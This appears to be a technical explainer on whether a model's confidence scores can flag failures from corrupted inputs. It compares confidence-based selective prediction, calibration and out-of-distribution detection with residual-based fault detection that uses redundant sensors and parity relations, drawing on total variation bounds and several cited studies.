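# Can a model's own confidence be trusted to flag failures caused by corrupted inputs?

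## Confidence scores, corrupted inputs and how a monitor is judged

A machine learning model computes its answer from an input, such as a photograph, a set of sensor readings, a document or the output of a software tool. An input is corrupted when it misrepresents the world, for example because a lens has fogged over, a pressure gauge has stuck or a web page states something false. The defect that corrupts the input is called a fault, and a wrong answer from the model is called a failure. Many faults cause no failure, and models also fail on uncorrupted inputs.

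A monitor is a procedure that raises an alarm when the system it watches has probably failed. For most models, the monitor that takes the least extra computation is the model's own confidence, a number that comes with the answer and should drop when the answer is doubtful. Engineers usually handle faulty sensors differently. They compare measurements that should agree and track the difference, called the residual. This is the detection step of fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR). Confidence is attractive because it needs no second sensor.

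### From an input to a confidence score

A classifier is a model that picks one label from a fixed list. A neural network classifier first computes one raw number per label, the logit z, and then turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a network that sorts animal photographs computes logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the network answers "cat". The probabilities add up to one whatever the picture shows, and there is no entry for "none of these". Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a cat-dog classifier may confidently label an airplane as a cat or a dog if the picture contains the features that separate cats from dogs.

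A confidence score is any number a model gives for how likely its answer is to be right. The simplest is the largest output probability, which is 0.67 in the example. Another is the entropy of the probabilities, H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, which measures how widely they are spread over the labels. High entropy means low confidence. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability, and for three labels it peaks at 1.58 bits when they are equally likely. In the example it is 1.20 bits. Predictions with the same largest probability can differ in entropy, which is lower for probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 than for 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

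Measuring agreement among repeated samples takes more computing. Rabanser (2025) describes two versions for classifiers in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*. A deep ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks, each trained from a different random start. Monte Carlo dropout uses one network and switches off a random selection of its units on each pass. The procedure is cruder for a language model. The user asks the same question ten times with random sampling on, and if eight of the answers match, the agreement is 0.8.

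A user can also ask a language model how sure it is and get a reply such as "90% sure". The model generates that number as text, just as it generates the answer, so the number need not match the model's output probabilities.

### Answering only when the score is high enough

Confidence scores are usually used for selective prediction, in which a model answers when the score passes a threshold and otherwise abstains. The idea goes back to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition, which gave the machine a "reject option". In the scheme Rabanser sets out, a correct answer has no penalty, a wrong one has a penalty of 1, and abstaining has a fixed penalty c. If the most likely label has probability p of being right, answering has an average penalty of 1 − p, so the model should answer when p is at least 1 − c. If the penalty for abstaining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the threshold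 is 80%. This rule is only guaranteed to be right if p is the true probability, and a network's softmax output is only an estimate of it.

In general form, let f(x) be the model's answer to input x, s(x) its confidence score and t the threshold. The system returns f(x) if s(x) ≥ t and abstains otherwise. Two quantities describe how it performs, where Y is the correct answer to a random input X:

- Coverage is the share of inputs on which the model answers, P(s(X) ≥ t).
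- Selective risk is the error rate among the inputs on which it answers, P(f(X) ≠ Y | s(X) ≥ t).

An operator can work out coverage just by counting abstentions, but calculating selective risk requires the correct answers, which in real use often arrive late or never.

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to set the threshold. One can fix a target risk and look for the rule with the highest coverage, or fix a minimum coverage and look for the rule with the lowest risk. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) fixed the target risk when they brought the method to deep networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. Their algorithm sorts a set of labelled examples by a trained network's confidence score, then uses binary search to find a threshold. At each candidate threshold, it counts the errors among the accepted examples and uses the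 binomial distribution to work out how high the true error rate could plausibly be. The user chooses both the target risk and the acceptable chance that the true error rate exceeds it.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the target was an error rate of at most 1%, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding it. The resulting classifier answered 79% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. Its confidence score was the largest output probability, chosen because it had worked better than Monte Carlo dropout on ImageNet, a much bigger photograph collection. When each method answered 60% of the ImageNet images, the error rate was 10% with the largest probability and more than 20% with dropout.

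The guarantee holds only if the inputs the model receives in use come from the same distribution as the labelled examples used to set the threshold. Corrupted inputs may well break that condition. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) found in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that guarantees from this algorithm start to fail on corrupted images.

### Calibration and ranking

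People often call a confidence score good when it is calibrated, meaning that it matches accuracy on average, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. The common measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by each bin's share of the answers. For example, a model might give 60 answers with a confidence of 0.9 and 40 with a confidence of 0.6. If 48 of the 60 (80%) and 24 of the 40 (60%) are right, the gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

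But calibration describes groups of answers, and a monitor has to pick out individual ones. A model that is right on 80% of inputs and gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 has zero calibration error. Yet any threshold would accept either all of its answers or none, so the score is useless for finding errors. Similarly, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) note in *Calibrated Selective Classification* that a predictor that always gives the average frequency of an outcome is calibrated without necessarily being accurate. Conversely, a badly calibrated score can separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, as when a model gives 0.51 to each right answer and 0.50 to each wrong one.

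A threshold relies on how well the score ranks failures against correct answers, which is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen correct answer, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. Suppose three correct answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5. The wrong answer has the lower confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A model that always returns a confidence of 0.8 has an AUROC of 0.5, because every pair is a tie.

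Jaeger and colleagues encountered a case in which rounding damaged the ranking of confidence scores but left calibration essentially intact, because it changed each probability so little. Their vision transformer, a type of image network, classified CIFAR-10 with almost 99% accuracy. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the softmax step rounded the top probability to exactly 1 for about 82% of the images, which erased the order among them. The AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.95 in 64-bit arithmetic.

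Recalibrating a model may therefore do little to improve its ability to flag failures. Many recalibration methods rescale the confidence scores without changing their order, so at any given coverage the system accepts the same inputs as before and makes the same errors on them. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) makes this argument and tests temperature scaling, a popular method that divides all the logits by one constant before the softmax. Temperature scaling can reorder inputs slightly. In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class counterpart to CIFAR-10, it consistently lowered the calibration error but left selective performance largely unchanged. Deep ensembles of five networks helped the most, because averaging several networks changes which answers get low confidence scores.

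Jaeger and colleagues measure selective performance with a form of the risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves. For a model that is right on 90% of inputs, the best possible curve stays at zero risk until coverage reaches 90%, because an ideal score ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. Real curves start to rise earlier. The area under the curve summarizes it in one number. They prefer this number to AUROC for comparing methods because AUROC ignores how many failures there are, so a method that makes the classifier worse can still score higher if the added failures are easy to detect.

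### False alarms and missed detections

A monitor can fail by raising an alarm when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or by raising none when something is (a missed detection). In selective prediction, each abstention acts as an alarm, so abstaining on an input the model would have got right is a false alarm, and a wrong answer that passes the threshold is a missed detection. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) link false alarms to lower availability, because the system throws away good answers, and missed detections to lower safety.

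Changing the threshold trades missed failures against false alarms. AUROC summarises this trade-off over all thresholds, which is convenient for comparing confidence scores. But a working system runs at a single threshold, and a score with a respectable AUROC can still perform poorly there.

### Ways for an input to be corrupted

Corrupted inputs differ in what they leave for a confidence score to react to.

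The simplest case is corruption that visibly removes information, such as fog, blur, static or missing pages. Confidence seems most promising as a warning sign here, because there is less evidence for any one label, so the probabilities may spread out and the score may fall.

An unfamiliar input is one unlike the training data. A fault can produce one, for instance when a failing camera shifts all the colours, but one can also arise without a fault. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects natural examples, including tissue slides from a hospital outside the training set and wildlife photographs from new camera traps. Such a slide is not strictly corrupted, since it shows the tissue correctly. Researchers call both kinds of input out-of-distribution, and a model may fail on either.

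Plausible false content looks like a valid input but is wrong about the world. Examples include a gauge stuck at a normal reading, a forged document, and a tool result with the right format but the wrong number. Such an input may support the wrong answer as well as a true input would support the right one, in which case we should expect the model to have high confidence in the wrong answer.

### Is the input corrupted, or is the output wrong?

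Much research has in practice treated detecting a classifier's errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs as the same problem. Methods meant to catch errors are often tested on whether they can tell unfamiliar images from familiar ones. The reported AUROC then measures how well a method separates the two kinds of image, not how well it separates correct answers from wrong ones.

Detecting altered inputs is different from detecting wrong outputs. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in steps and measured a network's accuracy, which fell from 94% on the untouched pictures to 80% at the first step. If alarms are judged by whether the output was wrong, an alarm on every picture brightened by that amount would have been false four times out of five. The network was also wrong on about 6% of the untouched pictures, which a detector of altered inputs is not designed to flag.

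To measure how much this matters, they simulated a perfect detector of unusual inputs, which they could do because they had built the test sets themselves. They ran it on 54 combinations of dataset and network, and in most of them it missed more than 7% of the network's errors. Even in the easiest condition, pictures from classes outside the training set, where the network cannot be right, the median share of errors missed was above 7%. The detector did worse with altered pictures and deliberate attacks. These results are an upper limit for the approach, because the simulated detector made no mistakes at its own task. Fisch and colleagues make the general point that a shift in the inputs is neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting accuracy.

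Confidence scores are also a poor way to tell whether an input is unfamiliar. The output probabilities express uncertainty about which of the known labels to assign. Li and colleagues looked at ordinary ImageNet photographs that contain several objects, so more than one label would be reasonable. The scores for these photographs were so uncertain that using them to distinguish the photographs from pictures of unfamiliar classes gave an AUROC of only about 0.6. They also tested 14 image models at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar pictures. On average, scores computed from the models' outputs led to more than 60% of the unfamiliar pictures being accepted too.

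A maintenance crew wants to know that a sensor has failed even if the model coped, while whoever acts on the model's answer mostly wants to know whether it is wrong. Residuals help detect the sensor failure, and confidence is meant to indicate whether the answer is wrong. A fair comparison of the two states which of these each is being tested on.

### An illustration with 1,000 inputs

In this invented example, a model handles 1,000 inputs a day and answers whenever its confidence passes a fixed threshold. One day the inputs are clean, and on another a fault corrupts all of them.

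| | Clean inputs | Corrupted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Answered | 900 | 880 |
| Coverage | 90% | 88% |
| Wrong answers among those given | 18 | 352 |
| Selective risk | 2% | 40% |

The abstention rule worked as specified on both days, but it withheld only 20 more inputs on the bad day. Even if all 120 inputs on which the model abstained that day would have produced errors, 352 of the 472 potential failures still got through, a missed-detection rate of at least about 75%.

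Good calibration on the clean day does not guarantee good calibration on the second. If the model's average confidence was 98% on both days, it equaled accuracy on the first day but exceeded it by 38 percentage points on the second. The operator cannot measure this gap without the correct answers, which are not available.

An alarm that sounds when coverage drops to 880 would catch this fault, but it would also produce false alarms. If the inputs are independent and the model answers each with probability 0.9, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 9.5 and will fall to 880 or below on roughly one clean day in fifty. A drop of two percentage points in coverage also gives no indication that the number of wrong answers has risen nearly twentyfold.

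## Theory: what a score computed from the corrupted input can and cannot detect

A confidence score is a function of the input the model received. The weights stay the same after training, so two identical inputs get the same score, even if one came from a working sensor and the other from a broken one. Methods such as Monte Carlo dropout add random numbers, but these carry no information about the sensor. How well any such score can detect corruption therefore depends on how often corrupted inputs look like clean ones.

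### The total variation bound

Let P be the distribution of clean inputs and Q the distribution of corrupted ones, with densities p(x) and q(x). Let a(x) be the probability that an alarm sounds on input x. For an alarm that sounds when the confidence score s(x) is below a threshold t, a(x) is 1 when s(x) < t and 0 otherwise. The false alarm rate is the average of a(x) over clean inputs, and the detection rate is the average of a(x) over corrupted inputs.

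The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of inputs B:

TV(P, Q) = sup_B |P(B) − Q(B)| = ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx

The total variation distance between two distributions is 0 when they are the same and 1 when they never overlap. Bates and Tecchio (2024), in *6.S951 Modern Mathematical Statistics Fall 2024*, use the example of one quantity spread evenly from −1 to 1 and another spread evenly from 0 to 2, which are a distance of ½ apart. An alarm that sounds for values above 1 never sounds for the first quantity and sounds for half the values of the second.

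No alarm can have a detection rate that exceeds its false alarm rate by more than this distance. The proof takes one line:

detection − false alarms = ∫ a(x)[q(x) − p(x)] dx ≤ ∫_{q>p} [q(x) − p(x)] dx = TV(P, Q)

Where q is smaller than p, the integrand is zero or negative, so dropping that region cannot lower the total. Where q is larger, setting a(x) to 1 cannot lower it either. The total then equals the distance TV(P, Q), because the two distributions differ most on the set where q exceeds p. An alarm that sounds exactly on that set reaches the limit. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, proves the equivalent result that the false alarm rate and the missed-detection rate add up to at least 1 − TV(P, Q).

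If the distance is 0.2, we can pair clean inputs with corrupted ones so that the two inputs are identical in 80% of pairs. An alarm computed from the input can't distinguish clean from corrupted in those pairs.

Better engineering cannot remove this limit. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) applies the inequality to software that judges from a single essay whether a student or an AI wrote it. If the AI's writing is within a distance of 0.05 of some student's, and the university wants no student to face a false alarm rate above 1%, the software can catch at most 6% of the AI's essays. Garland proposes collecting more evidence, such as drafts or an oral defence.

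A score can also fall well short of the limit, because it summarizes the input and may discard the part that reveals the fault. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) describes a program that an AI agent wrote to play Seaquest, an arcade game in which a submarine rescues divers. One of the program's checks tested whether touching a diver added one diver to the submarine's load. The researchers then changed the game so that divers swam away. The submarine no longer touched any, so the check had nothing to test. Rescues fell from 3.6 per episode to none, but the program's checks raised no alarm in ten episodes. A monitor that tracked general statistics of the game's records, including how often the number of carried divers changed, raised an alarm in all ten.

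The same inequality applies to failures. If P is the distribution of inputs the model gets right, Q the distribution of those it gets wrong, and D the distance between them, then no function of the input can detect wrong answers at a rate higher than its false alarm rate plus D. Its AUROC therefore cannot exceed 1 − (1 − D)²/2, the area under this bound when the detection rate is capped at 1.

### One sensor and one reading

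Suppose a temperature varies from one reading to the next around an average of 100 degrees, with a standard deviation of 10. The sensor adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, and both the temperature and the noise are normally distributed. Variances add, so clean readings have a standard deviation of √(10² + 1²) ≈ 10.05. A fault then adds 5 degrees to every reading.

If an operator accepts a 5% false alarm rate, the alarm should sound above 100 + 1.645 × 10.05, or about 116.5 degrees. Faulty readings average 105, so a faulty reading sets it off only if it is more than 11.5 degrees, or 1.15 standard deviations, above that average. About 12.6% are that high, and the alarm misses the other 87.4%.

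By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best alarm for a given false alarm rate sounds for the readings x with the highest ratio q(x)/p(x). Here the ratio rises steadily with the reading, so the best alarm is a cut-off on the reading. An operator who did not know the direction of the fault would have to watch both ends of the range and catch only about 7.9% of faults.

The total variation distance in this example is about 0.196, so the detection rate can exceed the false alarm rate by at most about 19.6 percentage points. To reach that maximum, the operator would have to set the cut-off at 102.5 degrees, which would catch about 60% of the faulty readings but also flag about 40% of the clean ones.

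Ordinary variation in the temperature makes the fault hard to detect from one sensor. The sensor noise matters little, because the fault is five times as large. If the operator knew that the true temperature was 100, only the noise would obscure the fault, and the distance would be 0.99. Comparing two sensors cancels out most of the variation in temperature.

Waiting for more readings can help. With 25 independent readings, an alarm on their average would catch about 80% of faults at the same false alarm rate. But real temperatures usually drift slowly, so successive readings are far from independent. And a true 5-degree rise in the average temperature would produce the same readings as a fault.

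A model that reads this sensor faces the same limit, however good it is. Suppose it must decide whether the temperature is above 100, and it has learned the statistics of clean readings exactly, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated on them. The true temperature is 98. Given a clean reading of 98, the model answers "below" with 98% confidence. With the fault, the reading is 103, and the model answers "above" with 99.9% confidence. Its confidence is higher because 103 is further from the boundary of 100 than 98 is.

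### Lost evidence

Confidence is most likely to flag a failure when corruption removes information from the input. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on inputs increasingly different from the training data, including the artificially degraded photographs of CIFAR-10-C. As the difference grew, the outputs tended towards a constant. This constant was close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input, which for a classifier is the frequency of each label in the training data. With ten equally common classes, that means 10% for each, the lowest confidence possible.

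Kang and colleagues propose that the later layers of a network respond mostly to the patterns that training inputs produce. A strange input overlaps less with those patterns, so its signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. The output then depends mainly on the constant terms in each layer, which together give roughly the label frequencies in the training data. They observed the shrinking signal when they rotated handwritten digits or added noise to photographs.

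This is good evidence that confidence often falls, but the trend is in averages over whole test sets, and the researchers found exceptions, such as images altered deliberately to fool the network. Confidence can also stay high when one label is much more common than the rest. If 97% of the scans in a training set are healthy, the best prediction without seeing a scan is "healthy" with 97% confidence. A network that made this prediction for a blank scan would pass a 90% confidence threshold.

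Kang and colleagues avoid this by training the network to predict the reward for each possible choice: 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, guessing without using the image earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average, so abstaining is better. A network that falls back on its constant output therefore abstains. Theory does not settle whether confidence falls as fast as accuracy. The experiments on abstention with degraded images test this.

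### Unfamiliar inputs

Unfamiliar inputs may be nothing like the training data. The total variation distance between the two distributions is then close to 1, and some function of the input could detect the unfamiliar inputs almost perfectly, but the model's confidence is not necessarily that function.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for a very common type of network. Its units compute max(0, t), which is zero for negative t and equals t for positive t. A network built from these units is piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

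Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. Since there are only finitely many regions, the input eventually enters one and never leaves it. From there on, the logit for label k is

zₖ(αx) = α(vₖ · x) + bₖ

where vₖ and bₖ are fixed for that region. The gap between any two logits grows in proportion to α unless their slopes happen to be equal. Softmax depends only on these gaps, so the label with the steepest slope ends up with a probability that approaches 1. With two labels, a gap of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88. Ten times further out the gap is about 20, and the confidence differs from 1 by about two parts in a billion. The result holds for almost every direction, under the mild condition that no two labels have the same slopes within a region.

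Hein and colleagues point out that neither a reject option nor temperature scaling solves the problem, because both work on an output that is already extreme. They also note that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and so an image cannot move arbitrarily far from the training data. The theorem is more relevant to raw numerical inputs, such as a pressure channel that switches from kilopascals to pascals and sends values a thousand times too large.

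Changes to a network's training or design can help. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence on noise images, which also lowered confidence on many unrelated photographs. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that provably dominates the original ones as the input moves far from the training data. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved a result about layer normalization, a step that rescales the signals inside a network. In the limit of infinitely wide networks, a single such step keeps the average output bounded for any input, while networks without one can produce arbitrarily large outputs. Small networks behaved the same way in their experiments.

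A bounded output can still be confident. Even if the gap between two logits never exceeds 10, confidence can reach 0.99995. So under the more recent result, confidence far from the training data isn't guaranteed to be extreme, but it isn't guaranteed to be low either.

Hein's theorem and Kang's experiments are compatible because the theorem concerns inputs scaled up without limit, while the experiments mostly concern images whose pixel values stay within the normal range. Even with both results, it is hard to predict how a model's confidence will behave on a new kind of fault.

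### Plausible false content

If a fault replaces true content with false content that is just as likely to occur in a clean input, the distributions P and Q are the same and the total variation distance is zero. Every alarm based only on the input then has a detection rate equal to its false alarm rate, which is no better than chance.

An ensemble has the same limitation, because each member's output is a function of the same input, and so is any average of those outputs or measure of their disagreement. This also applies to a second model that reads that input, even if a different company trained it on different data. If a database tool returns 4,310 instead of the correct 4,130, and both are ordinary values for that field, the two models may well agree on the wrong answer, and their agreement is evidence that they read the input the same way, not that the input is correct.

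A score computed from the corrupted input cannot detect false content that fits everything else in the input as well as the truth would. Less plausible content may be detectable. For example, a second model may know things the first does not, and it should flag a document that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome. True documents hardly ever do that, so the distance between the corrupted input and true ones is large. The distance also depends on how much the monitor reads. If a gauge is stuck at a normal value, a single reading looks fine, but an hour of perfectly constant readings looks odd.

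Kang and colleagues assume that the inputs change while the relation between input and correct answer stays the same as in training. Plausible false content instead changes that relation while leaving the inputs looking the same. The model's confidence still reflects the old relation, so it can stay exactly as high as before while accuracy falls sharply.

### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

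Li and colleagues object to any use of a trained classifier to detect unfamiliar inputs. Some detection scores use the classifier's outputs and reflect uncertainty about which known label is correct. Others use its features, the internal numbers from which it computes the logits, and measure how far these are from the features of the training data. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance to the nearest class average, adjusted for the spread of the training features. Li and colleagues argue that neither kind of score estimates the probability that the input came from a different distribution.

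Their clearest example is a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. Its training didn't require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, and its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. Using the Mahalanobis distance to tell dogs from the three training classes gave an AUROC of 0.54, barely above chance.

The usual remedies did not remove the problem:

- Members of an ensemble disagree because the training data leave some room for doubt. More data of the familiar kind reduce that doubt, so the ensemble's members agree more, on unfamiliar inputs too.
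- Training a network to be uncertain on a sample of outliers helped it detect most kinds of new object. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered pictures of objects the network knew.
- An extra "none of these" class worked only for objects similar to the examples used to train it. A network that had seen cups and skyscrapers as outliers recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice.

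The total variation bound helps locate the fault in these methods. A dog and a cat differ plainly in their pixels, so the distance between the inputs is large, but the features have lost that difference. Li and colleagues estimated this loss by training a classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has. Even with features from a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data, over 5% error remained on a hard test set. Their argument is strong against reusing a classifier's own outputs or features, but it does not show that the input lacks the information needed to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

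The objection also concerns detecting unfamiliar inputs, but a failure monitor can ignore those that the model gets right. Li and colleagues themselves point out that networks are designed to keep their predictions steady under mild changes to the input. The objection still applies to new kinds of object, because a network that knows only cats, airplanes and trucks is always wrong about a dog, and the monitor misses the error when the network is confident.

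In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) tested both targets on the same medical images. They trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and on breast ultrasound images without annotations, then tested them on images that contained these artefacts. The table gives the AUROC for ResNet18, one of their two network types.

| Task | Largest output probability | Mahalanobis distance |
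|---|---|---|
| Spotting skin photographs with rulers | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Spotting wrong diagnoses, skin | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Spotting ultrasound images with annotations | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Spotting wrong diagnoses, ultrasound | 0.66 | 0.53 |

Feature distance was much better at detecting the artefacts, and confidence was better at detecting errors. The other network type showed the same pattern, with confidence's advantage on errors ranging from 0.02 to 0.14. This modestly supports the reply to Li and colleagues. An AUROC of 0.66 means that confidence ranks a wrong diagnosis as safer than a correct one about a third of the time. Using an ensemble changed these figures by no more than 0.002.

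Anthony and Kamnitsas also edited the artefacts out of 478 images and compared the diagnoses before and after. Some artefacts had raised the network's confidence. Others had turned a wrong diagnosis into a correct one, and these lucky answers make confidence look more reliable when one measures only errors. They recommend filtering by feature distance first and then by confidence, although this rejects more images.

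### Why guarantees on selective risk assume exchangeable data

Conformal prediction is a popular family of methods that provides a statistical guarantee without assumptions about the model or the shape of the data distribution. But it requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the examples would not change their joint distribution.

Suppose an operator has 99 calibration examples with known answers and scores each by how badly the model did. If a new example is exchangeable with these, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the ranking, so the chance that its score is above the 95th lowest calibration score is 5%. This argument relies only on exchangeability, which no longer holds when a fault affects only inputs received after calibration. Corrupted examples may then cluster among the worst scores.

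Guarantees on selective risk have the same weakness. In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) calculate how to certify an error rate of at most 10% from 200 calibration examples, with at most a 10% chance that the certificate is wrong. Their method divides that chance equally among the 200 possible thresholds, which leaves 0.05% for each. A threshold that accepts only the 73 most confident examples passes if the model classifies all of them correctly, because an error rate above 10% would produce 73 correct answers in a row less than 0.05% of the time. But those 73 examples came from working equipment, so they provide no evidence about broken equipment.

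Zhou and Wang measured what happens when the condition fails by simulating six groups of inputs that differed in error rate and in how well the score worked. When they used a mix of all six groups for both calibration and testing, the two tightest certified methods exceeded their risk limit in at most 1% of trials. When they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, the same methods exceeded it in 9% to 30% of trials, depending on the limit.

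The guarantee failed because of particular groups. One task was to detect abnormal sounds in recordings of seven types of machine. For the detector examined in detail, the guarantee at a 40% risk limit failed in 63% of the trials that had valves in the test set and in none of the others. Setting the threshold for the worst calibration group mostly repaired the guarantee in the simulation. But at a 10% limit it cut coverage from 62% to 2%, and the guarantee still didn't apply to groups absent from calibration.

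The total variation distance between the joint distributions of inputs and correct answers in calibration and in use also limits how badly a guarantee can fail. The probability that the model answers and is wrong can rise by at most this distance. An alarm's ability to detect the change is limited by the distance between the input distributions alone, which can be zero even when the joint distance is large.

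Suppose a system has a selective risk of 2%, and a fault replaces a random tenth of its inputs with plausible false ones, all of which lead to wrong answers. Coverage and the distribution of confidence scores stay the same, but selective risk rises to 0.9 × 2% + 10% = 11.8%.

Some versions of conformal prediction account for a change in the input distribution. The weighted version gives each calibration example a weight of q(x)/p(x), so inputs that have become more common count for more. In this illustration the ratio is 1 for every input, so weighting does not change the threshold.

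## Theory: how redundant measurements produce a residual

The total variation bound depends on the alarm's inputs, so an engineer can loosen it by adding inputs. Hardware redundancy uses several sensors to measure one quantity, such as two thermometers in the same tank. Analytic redundancy uses a known relation between different quantities, or between one quantity and its past values. Either way, the engineer can estimate a reading from other readings, and the residual is the difference between the actual reading and the estimate.

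### Two thermometers

Take the earlier thermometer, whose readings vary with a standard deviation of about 10 because the temperature does, and which a fault shifts by 5 degrees. Now add a second thermometer of the same type, with its own independent noise. If x is the true temperature, n₁ and n₂ are the two noise terms and f is the fault, then

y₁ = x + n₁ + f

y₂ = x + n₂

r = y₁ − y₂ = n₁ − n₂ + f

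The true temperature cancels out of the residual r. Each noise term has a standard deviation of 1, so without a fault r has a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41. For a 5% false alarm rate, the alarm should sound when r exceeds 1.645 × √2 ≈ 2.33 degrees. With the fault, r averages 5, and the alarm catches about 97% of faulty readings, compared with 12.6% for the single thermometer. An operator who did not know the direction of the fault would watch both ends of the range and catch 94%, compared with 7.9% with one thermometer.

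The bound still holds, but it now applies to pairs of readings, and the distance between clean and faulty pairs is about 0.92 instead of 0.196. The best possible alarm based on both readings also does no better than 97%, so using only the difference between them makes the alarm almost no worse.

The model in the earlier example was 99.9% confident in a wrong answer because its thermometer read 103 instead of 98. Comparing that reading with one from a second thermometer would give a residual of about 5, more than twice the threshold, however confident the model was.

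Averaging over time also helps more than it did with one thermometer, because slow drift in the temperature cancels in the difference. If the noise is independent from one reading to the next, the average of 25 differences detects a 1-degree fault as often as a single difference detects a 5-degree one.

This assumes that the fault affects only one thermometer. A common-mode fault, such as a heater too close to both, could add 5 degrees to each reading. The residual would then stay near zero, and the alarm would sound no more often than it does without a fault. The residual also does not show which thermometer is wrong.

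### Different quantities and past readings

Duplicate sensors cost money and weight, and a relation between sensors of different types can sometimes replace them. Chow (1980), in *Failure Detection System Design Methodology*, separates direct redundancy, which links readings taken at the same moment, from temporal redundancy, which links readings over time. One of his examples of the latter is the relation between velocity v and acceleration a:

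v(k+1) = v(k) + Δ · a(k)

where k counts the readings and Δ is the time between them. Chow describes three ways to turn this relation into a residual:

- Direct comparison subtracts the previous velocity reading and the measured acceleration times Δ from the current velocity reading.
- Open-loop prediction takes one velocity reading at the start and then adds up the measured accelerations. The residual is the velocity reading minus this running total.
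- A filter makes the same prediction, but after each reading it moves its estimate a fraction h of the way towards the velocity reading.

Suppose the readings are one second apart and h is 0.5. The table shows the first four residuals after a fault in one of the two sensors, assuming no noise.

| Residual | Velocity sensor reads 4 m/s too high | Accelerometer reads 1 m/s² too high |
|---|---|---|
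| Direct comparison | 4, 0, 0, 0 | −1, −1, −1, −1 |
| Open-loop prediction | 4, 4, 4, 4 | −1, −2, −3, −4 |
| Filter | 4, 2, 1, 0.5 | −1, −1.5, −1.75, −1.88 |

The velocity fault disappears from the direct comparison after one step because the biased sensor then supplies both the current and the previous reading. It also fades from the filter because the filter's estimate gradually moves toward the biased velocity. It persists only in the open-loop prediction, which depends on the accelerometer alone after the first reading.

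The prediction accumulates the accelerometer's noise, so the operator occasionally has to restart it from a fresh velocity reading. If the restart comes after the fault, it copies the bias into the prediction, and the residual returns to zero.

### Parity relations

These residuals are all cases of one construction. Collect the readings from m sensors in a vector y and the unknown true quantities in a vector x. Then

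y = Cx + n + f

where the matrix C describes what each sensor measures, n is noise and f is the fault. Now choose a matrix V, other than zero, such that VC = 0. Multiplying the readings by V gives

r = Vy = VCx + Vn + Vf = Vn + Vf

The unknown quantities cancel whatever their values, leaving only noise and the fault. Each row of V is a parity relation, a weighted sum of readings that should be zero apart from noise. For the two thermometers, C is a column of two ones and V is the row (1, −1).

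Redundant sensors can measure different quantities, as when a pipe splits in two and has one meter on the inflow and one on each outflow. If nothing leaks, the inflow equals the sum of the outflows, so V is the row (1, −1, −1). Readings of 10.1, 6.0 and 4.0 litres per second give a residual of 0.1, which could be noise. If a fault adds 2 to the inflow reading, the residual becomes 2.1. The number of independent parity relations is the number of sensors minus the rank of C, where the rank is the number of independent unknowns that the sensors measure. Here it is 3 − 2 = 1.

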